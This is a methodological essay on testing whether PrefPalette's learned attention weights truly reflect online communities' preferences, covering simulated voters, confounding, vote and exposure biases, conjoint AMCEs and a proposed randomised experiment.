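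Next, the experimenter ranks the nineteen features by effect within each community and correlates the ranking with the profile. A rank correlation across nineteen features has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, and about two of the 45 communities should reach that by chance. Because erasure with rescaling favours large weights, the experimenter should also compute the correlation for weights assigned to features at random and check whether the real profile's correlation is higher.

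A correlation between weights and effects within each community may not reflect differences between communities. If stimulation had a large weight and a large effect in every community, it would raise all 45 correlations. To test the group-specific part, the experimenter subtracts each feature's average over all communities from both the weights and the effects, then correlates what remains. For a single feature such as verbosity, this means testing whether the communities that give it more weight are also the ones where changing it has more effect.

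Noise limits how high these correlations can be. If profiles from different seeds correlate at 0.8 and measured effects at 0.6, the correlation between weights and effects can't be expected to exceed the square root of 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.69. An observed value of 0.6 would be close to the highest value to expect.

When one feature dominates a community's votes, the order of the other eighteen is mostly noise. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) propose a measure for this situation, "probes-needed", in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*. It counts the items one has to check, from the largest weight down, to reach the item with the greatest measured influence. With nineteen features, a random order would need ten checks on average. Zhong and colleagues found that ordinary attention didn't reliably point to the influential words in their task, and that training it on words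 annotators had marked as reasons made it more faithful.

### Simulated groups with known weights

Every step so far compares one measurement with another, and both could be wrong. Simulated voters provide a known answer. The experimenter takes real pairs of comments and generates the votes from a formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁(x₁(A) − x₁(B)) + … + w₁₉(x₁₉(A) − x₁₉(B)))

Here x_i is a measurement of feature i and w_i is the simulated group's true weight on it, which can be negative. Barreto and colleagues used similar simulated raters, who liked or disliked measurable features such as length. The experimenter trains PrefPalette on the votes and checks whether the profile recovers the true importance of each feature. A feature's importance is the absolute value of w_i times the typical difference in x_i between two comments, because a feature that hardly varies can't affect many votes.

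If the measurements x_i are the predictors' own ratings, the simulation tests only the attention mechanism. If they come from elsewhere, such as a character count for verbosity, it also tests the labels. Running both versions would show whether an error comes from the attention mechanism or the labels.

Simulated groups could settle questions that real communities leave open. Three groups could differ only in the weight their votes give to sarcasm, set at 1, −1 and 0. If the model assigns sarcasm high attention for the first two groups and low attention for the third, attention measures importance without direction. Two groups with identical tastes could vote on comments from different forums, and any difference between their attention profiles would come from the comments. Another group could vote only by which comment was posted first. All nineteen features would then be irrelevant, but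 the softmax would still produce a profile that adds up to one, which would show what a meaningless profile looks like.

Real votes are more complicated than this formula, since readers respond to combinations of features and to things that aren't on any list. A profile that fails on simulated groups is therefore unlikely to be right about real ones, and even one that succeeds must still pass the tests on real comments.

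## From the model to the people: when a weight is evidence about a group

Suppose PrefPalette passes all the tests described so far. Its weight on verbosity for r/AskHistorians is stable from one training run to the next, the hidden state it multiplies represents length, and changing the length of a comment changes the score as much as the weight implies. The weight would be good evidence about the model. It could still misrepresent what the forum's readers prefer, because the model learned from votes on whatever comments people happened to write, and a vote depends on more than one feature of a comment.

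### Long answers and expert answers

An invented history forum has 400 answers, half of them by experts. Experts usually write long answers, and other people usually don't. Readers care only about expertise, so 70% of expert answers and 20% of the rest become popular, whatever their length.

| Author | Length | Answers | Popular answers | Share popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Long | 160 | 112 | 70% |
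| Expert | Short | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Other | Long | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Other | Short | 160 | 32 | 20% |

Overall, 60% of the long answers are popular, compared with 30% of the short ones. Nobody on this forum could gain votes by writing more, even though the correlation between length and popularity is 0.30, well above the 0.12 that Li and colleagues found on r/AskHistorians.

A preference model that can detect length but not expertise will learn to score long answers higher. If an experimenter lengthens an answer, its score will rise. The weight on verbosity is then faithful and the model-level causal claim is true, but the group-level claim is false. Tests on the model alone cannot expose the error, because the model does depend on length.

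PrefPalette takes the whole comment as input, so it can probably detect some signs of expertise, such as references to sources. But none of its nineteen features represents accuracy or expertise, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that preferences also depend on such qualities. Anything the model learns about expertise can affect the score only through the content path or through a feature that tends to accompany expertise, and verbosity is an obvious candidate.

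An analyst who knew which authors were experts could compare long and short answers within each group and find no effect of length. This works only because the forum has 40 short expert answers. If experts never wrote short answers, the analyst could not separate the effect of length from that of expertise using votes alone, however many votes there were.

### When an association in votes is causal

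Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which preference data support causal conclusions. They treat the replies that a person sees as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. Under three assumptions, the observed associations equal causal effects:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make when shown those replies.
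- Unconfoundedness: which replies a person sees is unrelated to how that person would judge them.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing.

Forums violate the second assumption because readers choose their own threads. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts using a chatbot. The experts ask about niche topics, so they get replies full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. The pooled data would then overstate how much a typical user likes jargon.

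The third assumption can't hold literally for text, since almost every reply is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features, so that a model can learn from other replies with the same combination of features. Strongly correlated features barely satisfy this weaker condition. To test the effect of this correlation, they took replies rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated choices using a formula that gave instruction-following three times as much weight. They trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on datasets in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees.

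| Correlation between the two features in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new examples with the same correlation (%) | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Accuracy on new examples with a negative correlation (%) | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Accuracy fell by less than two points on familiar kinds of data but by nearly seven on the reversed data. The models had increasingly confused the two features, but tests on similar data alone would hardly have shown it. The correlation in the original dataset was 0.63, so this isn't an extreme case. PrefPalette's accuracy on comments from the same forums and year as its training data is therefore weak evidence that the model has separated verbosity from whatever accompanies it.

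In another experiment, the confounder was the rater's own objective. Half of the simulated raters judged replies by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the helpfulness raters saw ordinary requests and the harmlessness raters saw attempts to provoke a harmful reply. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all three models did well on familiar combinations of rater and prompt but scored just under 55% on swapped ones, where guessing would get 50%. More mixing in the training data improved all three. Using a separate scoring head for each objective also helped, and further training to remove information about the objective from the shared representation helped most when the confounding was strong.

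Reddit communities resemble the case with no mixing. Voters in r/AskHistorians judge answers about history, and voters in r/RoastMe judge insults. The data contain almost nothing about how either group would judge the other's comments, so a claim that one group values verbosity more than the other is an extrapolation.

### Who saw the comment and who voted

A vote total also depends on how many people saw the comment. Suppose someone posts a short reply within minutes, and a thousand readers see it and give it a net upvote rate of 5%, or 50 votes. Someone else takes two hours to write a long reply, which only 200 readers see, and it gets a net upvote rate of 8%, or 16 votes. A dataset built from vote totals records the short reply as preferred, although the long reply was more popular among the readers who saw it. Exposure therefore hides a preference for length in this case, unlike expertise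 in the earlier example, which created the appearance of one.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that timing matters a lot. They describe the version of ValueScope in their comparison as the Dialog-RPT baseline with time information added. If nothing else differed between the two, timing accounts for ValueScope's whole lead of 2.8 points, more than twice the gain from all nineteen features. Comparing only comments posted at about the same time would reduce the problem but not remove it, because early votes also affect how prominently a site displays a comment.

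The totals are also distorted because they are upvotes minus downvotes. A comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes scores 10 and loses to one with 12 upvotes and no downvotes, even though it may have pleased five times as many people. Li and colleagues warn that upvotes can indicate local popularity more than what people consider desirable.

Moderators also decide which comments stay up to be voted on. On a strictly moderated forum such as r/AskHistorians, they remove many answers that break the rules. If the removed answers are mostly short, the remaining ones vary less in length, and the correlation between length and votes will understate how strongly the forum as a whole favors thorough answers.

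The people who vote may differ from those who only read. Imagine a forum with 10,000 members, of whom 500 vote regularly. If 60% of the voters and 30% of the others prefer long answers, a model trained on the votes will predict that the community prefers them, although only 31.5% of its members do. "Voters on this forum favour long answers" would be true, but "this community values verbosity" suggests that the preference extends to everyone in it.

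### What a forum discusses and what it values

Each profile is an average over a community's own comments, so it also reflects what the community discusses. Suppose PrefPalette gives verbosity a weight of 0.30 on factual questions and 0.10 on jokes, in every forum. A forum where 80% of the comments answer factual questions and the rest are jokes gets an average of 0.26, and a forum where 20% do gets 0.14. This difference comes entirely from the topics, even though the first forum appears to value verbosity almost twice as much as the second.

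Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates between a country with many old people and one with many young people. They solve it by applying each country's death rates by age to one standard population. An analyst can likewise average each group's weights over the same mix of comments. With half factual questions and half jokes, both forums get 0.20. If the averages still differed, the difference would come from how the model weights the features for each group.

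A forum's topics can reasonably be taken as evidence of what its members value, but we can find out that r/AskHistorians discusses history without a preference model. The weights are supposed to add information about how members judge what they read.

### The human check on r/AskHistorians

Li and colleagues did compare their profile with evidence from outside the model, namely the correlations between features and votes mentioned earlier. They give no intervals, but these are easy to approximate for the three features that annotators rated on 100 pairs each. For verbosity, they don't report how many comments they used.

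| Feature | Weight in the profile | Correlation with votes | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | High | 0.12 | Sample size not reported |
| Stimulation | High | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.29 |
| Security | Low | −0.04 | −0.23 to 0.16 |
| Power | Low | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.14 |

The three intervals overlap almost completely. The difference between stimulation and power is 0.16, with an interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.44 if the two sets of pairs were independent. Li and colleagues would have needed about 610 pairs for each feature to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 on its own would have taken about 780 pairs.

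The order of the four results matches the profile, but this is also weak evidence. If the weights were unrelated to the correlations, the two heavily weighted features would still have the two largest correlations one time in six. Noise in the ratings could also have lowered the observed correlations. If half the variation in the ratings were noise, an observed correlation of 0.10 would correspond to a true one of about 0.14. So the check doesn't count against the profile, but it falls well short of the validation that Li and colleagues claim.

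With a larger sample of thousands of pairs and all nineteen features, the check could establish that heavily weighted features are more strongly associated with votes, in either direction, than lightly weighted ones. This could reveal whether a model had learned the wrong associations, but not whether an association it had learned correctly was produced by something else. On the invented history forum, the same check would return a correlation of 0.30 and appear to confirm that readers value length.

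### Randomising the features

Experimenters can break these associations by assigning a reply's features at random. In a conjoint experiment, they show people pairs of options, with several features of each option set at random, and ask which option people prefer. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) explains that this design can separate the effects of those features, whereas a classical survey experiment can't identify which part of a multi-part treatment influenced people. If people prefer an answer that is longer, more formal and better sourced than its rival, their choice doesn't show which of the three differences mattered.

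The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For feature a, it is

AMCE of a = E[Y(1, U) − Y(0, U)]

Y(1, U) is 1 if a person would choose a reply that has the feature and 0 otherwise, and Y(0, U) is the same for a reply without it. U is all the other features in the comparison, which are the same in both terms. E is the average over people and the random values of U. Nobody can observe both terms for one person and one comparison, but independent randomisation lets us estimate the AMCE as a difference between choice rates. If people choose 55% of long replies and 45% of short ones, the estimated AMCE of length is 10 percentage points.

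In the history forum, this design would use a long version of half the expert answers and half the other answers. Long and short answers would then be equally popular, at 45% each, so the estimated effect of length would correctly be zero.

An AMCE depends on how often the other features occur in the experiment. Suppose extra length raises the chance of being chosen by 20 points for well-sourced answers and lowers it by 10 for unsourced ones. The AMCE is 5 points if half the answers have sources and 17 points if 90% do. The AMCE also depends on the mix of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect the ideal length of a summary to differ from that of a piece of creative writing, so the average from an experiment that mixes the two may not fit either.

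The AMCE also averages over people, so it combines how many of them like a feature with how strongly the feature affects their choices. If length raises the chance that a response is chosen by 50 points for 40% of readers and lowers it by 20 points for the other 60%, the AMCE is +8 points, although most readers prefer short answers. A positive AMCE for a group therefore doesn't imply that most of its members like the feature.

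### Comparing one group with another

A profile is interesting mainly because it differs between communities, but comparing groups has its own problems. Political scientists know one of them from Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2020). An AMCE describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. *When Subgroup Comparisons Mislead*, a textbook publisher's summary of the problem, warns against using AMCEs to describe how much different groups like something.

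Suppose an experiment includes short, medium and long replies, and each number is the percentage of the time a group chooses that length.

| Length | Group A (%) | Group B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 55 |
| Medium | 55 | 40 |
| Long | 55 | 55 |

The two groups choose long replies equally often. With short replies as the baseline, the effect of a long reply is +15 percentage points in group A and zero in group B. With medium replies as the baseline, it is zero in group A and +15 in group B. An analyst could conclude that either group likes long replies more, depending on an arbitrary choice of baseline. Reporting the percentage of times each group chooses each length avoids this.

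Another problem is that logit models, including Bradley–Terry, estimate how strongly a feature affects choices relative to how unpredictable the choices are. Suppose two groups have identical tastes, but one votes more carelessly. The careful group might have coefficients of 1.0 for verbosity and −0.5 for sarcasm, and the careless group 0.5 and −0.25. A verbose reply would beat an otherwise equal one 73% of the time in the careful group and 62% in the careless one. Both coefficients are twice as large in the careful group because its votes are more predictable, so they don't show that it values verbosity twice as much. The ratio between the two coefficients is the same in both groups.

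Such differences can also arise when the model lacks a feature that matters to one group. If one group cares a great deal about accuracy and the model has no feature for it, that group's choices will appear more random under the model, and its other coefficients will shrink. An analyst should therefore compare ratios of coefficients, or check whether all of one group's coefficients are smaller. AMCEs have the same problem, since careless choices pull every percentage towards 50.

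### Learned weights and experimental effects in one study

*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) estimates both learned weights and AMCEs from the same choices. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on a public issue. Organisers usually set quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. Kalayci and colleagues wanted to know which characteristics matter to the public.

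In one of their surveys, 576 people in the United Kingdom each made ten choices between two hypothetical members of an assembly on climate change, picking the one who would better represent them. Each candidate had nine features, including age, region, political party and level of concern about the climate, and each feature matched the respondent's about half of the time, at random. The AMCE is the change in the chance of being chosen when a feature goes from a match to a mismatch, averaged over all respondents. For example, someone who chose 6 of the 10 candidates who matched her on age and 4 of the 10 who didn't would have an individual effect of −0.20.

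Kalayci and colleagues also trained a model to predict the choices. It isn't an attention model, but like one it learns a non-negative weight for each named feature:

distance = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₉δ₉

Each δ is the gap between the respondent and the candidate on one feature, and the model picks the candidate at the smaller distance. It correctly predicted 68.7% of choices by people outside its training data. To compare the two methods, Kalayci and colleagues scaled the weights and the absolute AMCEs so that each set adds up to one.

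| Feature | Share of learned weight | Share of absolute AMCEs |
|---|---|---|
| Political party | 0.191 | 0.278 |
| Climate concern | 0.340 | 0.218 |

Climate concern has the largest learned weight, but party has the largest AMCE. Confounding can't explain this reversal, because both columns come from the same people's choices between the same randomised candidates.

Kalayci and colleagues attribute it to how the model encodes the features. Any difference in party counts as a gap of 1. Climate concern has four levels, from "not at all" to "very", so neighbouring levels are only 1/3 apart, and the weight of 0.340 is the penalty for a mismatch across the whole scale. A one-level mismatch carries a penalty of about 0.11, less than the 0.191 for a different party. Most mismatches in the survey were small, because most people were fairly or very concerned. The average mismatch covered roughly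 0.4 of the scale, for a penalty of about 0.14. On that measure party comes first, as it does in the AMCEs.

They tested the explanation by refitting the model with every mismatch counted as 1, and the reversal disappeared. Both original rankings were therefore correct, but one was based on the penalty for the largest possible gap and the other on the penalty for a typical one. PrefPalette's weights are harder to interpret than either because they multiply hidden states that have no common scale.

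The study also compares groups of respondents. When people chose members for a general-purpose assembly, a mismatch on age lowered a candidate's chances by 20.8 points among respondents aged 16 to 29 and by 10.3 to 11.9 points in the older groups. A mismatch on gender lowered them by 12.4 points among women and 4.6 among men. Kalayci and colleagues call these results descriptive because they made many comparisons and didn't formally test the differences. It would be useful to check whether the youngest respondents also reacted more strongly to mismatches on everything else. That would suggest that they chose more consistently, rather than that they cared especially about age.

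Even a randomised experiment measures only the features its designers include. When Kalayci and colleagues asked the 576 respondents what else would help, 179 named something new, most often qualities such as listening and openness. The experiment can't show how much these additions matter, just as PrefPalette's profile can't show how much readers value accuracy.

### Whether a group has one profile

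A group profile is most informative when the group's members have similar tastes. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, examined how people's judgments differ, using ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people rated faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. His model represents each item by features that are the same for everyone, and each person by four numbers estimated from a few of that person's ratings.

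These numbers captured people's tastes well but contained very little information about who the people were. In one dataset, the numbers estimated from 40 faces explained 71% of the variation in how much people preferred male to female faces. For artworks, they explained 82% to 85% of the variation in preference for abstract over figurative art. But when a classifier used the numbers for faces to sort raters into four groups by sex and sexual orientation, it placed them correctly only 33% of the time, against 25% by chance. The numbers for artworks contained no detectable information about age or sex.

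Higashi also compared a model that lets people strengthen or weaken shared preferences with one that also lets them reverse a preference. The first model resembles a pooled version of PrefPalette, in which all communities share a scoring vector and differ only in their non-negative weights. The first model was sufficient for faces. For artworks, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.432 with no individual differences to 0.554 with reweighting and 0.575 with reversals, so most of the gain didn't require reversing a preference. Still, 28% of the raters fell on the opposite side from the population on the main dimension, which runs from abstract to figurative. These raters were the end of a single broad distribution of tastes that extended past zero, not a separate group.

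The result also depended on who was rating. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated a subset of the same artworks, reweighting raised the correlation by only 0.028, and the smaller numbers of raters and ratings didn't explain the difference. People whose taste in art ran against the majority's were also not clearly more or less likely to differ from the majority on fashion or landscapes. A profile may therefore apply only to the people sampled and the kind of thing they judged.

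This is a reanalysis of existing data without a preregistered plan, and none of the data concerns replies to questions. The reanalysis gives more reason to doubt profiles of demographic groups than profiles of online communities. People join a forum partly for its style, so its members may have more similar tastes than people of the same age or sex. This isn't certain, so an experiment on a community should report how much its members vary as well as their average.

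### A randomised test of a profile

An experimenter could test the profiles directly by showing the same texts to members of several communities. For verbosity, the natural choices are r/AskHistorians and r/NoStupidQuestions, which are at the two extremes on that weight, plus at least one other forum. The experimenter should recruit both regular voters and people who read without voting, and report the two groups' results separately.

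Matching the sample to a community's age and gender would not make it representative in other respects. Kalayci and colleagues drew assemblies of 40 people from their respondents and measured how far each assembly's mix of climate concern was from the full sample's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The average distance was 0.094 for purely random assemblies, 0.095 with demographic quotas, and 0.091 with quotas for both demographics and party. Only a quota for climate concern itself reduced the distance substantially, to 0.035. By the same reasoning, the experimenter should recruit with quotas for how often people vote.

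The experiment would use pairs of replies to the same question, drawn from several forums. A language model rewrites each reply into a long and a short version, with a second rewrite to cancel side effects, and annotators check that the two versions make the same points. For each participant, a coin toss decides which reply appears in its long version and which in its short one. The experimenter hides authors, dates and vote counts, and randomises the order.

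Suppose reply 1 is better than reply 2. Readers choose it 80% of the time when it is the longer reply and 70% of the time when it is the shorter one. They therefore choose the longer reply 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, an average of 55%. The difference in quality cancels out, and the remaining 5 points above an even split are the effect of length. If this average is 55% for r/AskHistorians and 50% for r/NoStupidQuestions, detecting the 5-point difference with 80% probability takes about 1,570 choices per group, or 157 people making ten choices each. The number needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because choices by the same person, or about the same reply, are not independent.

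PrefPalette should then score the same pairs. If it predicts that the long version wins 60% of the time for r/AskHistorians and members choose it 50% of the time, the model probably learned from something that accompanies length in real votes. If the predictions match the members' choices, the experimenter can repeat the test for other features and check whether larger weights go with larger effects. The experiment also shows the sign of each effect, which the weight doesn't. A pooled version of PrefPalette that takes only the text as input would make the same prediction for every group, so it couldn't represent any real difference between them.

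Li and colleagues argue against relying on surveys because people who know that someone is studying their preferences may choose what seems respectable, which is partly why they train on votes. In their example, an annotator picks a nature documentary over a reality show they would rather watch. An experimenter could reduce this effect by building a mock forum where participants read and vote as usual, with the versions still assigned at random.

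The mock forum could also test whether the profiles differ because people expect different things in each forum or because the forums attract people with different tastes. Votes leave this open. Many people presumably read both r/AskHistorians and r/NoStupidQuestions, and the same person may want a thorough answer on one and a quick answer on the other. The experimenter can randomise which forum's name and rules appear at the top of the page, regardless of which community a participant comes from. If the effect of length changes with the name and is the same for members of both communities, the difference between the profiles reflects expectations. If the effect changes with the participants' community and not with the name, the difference reflects tastes.
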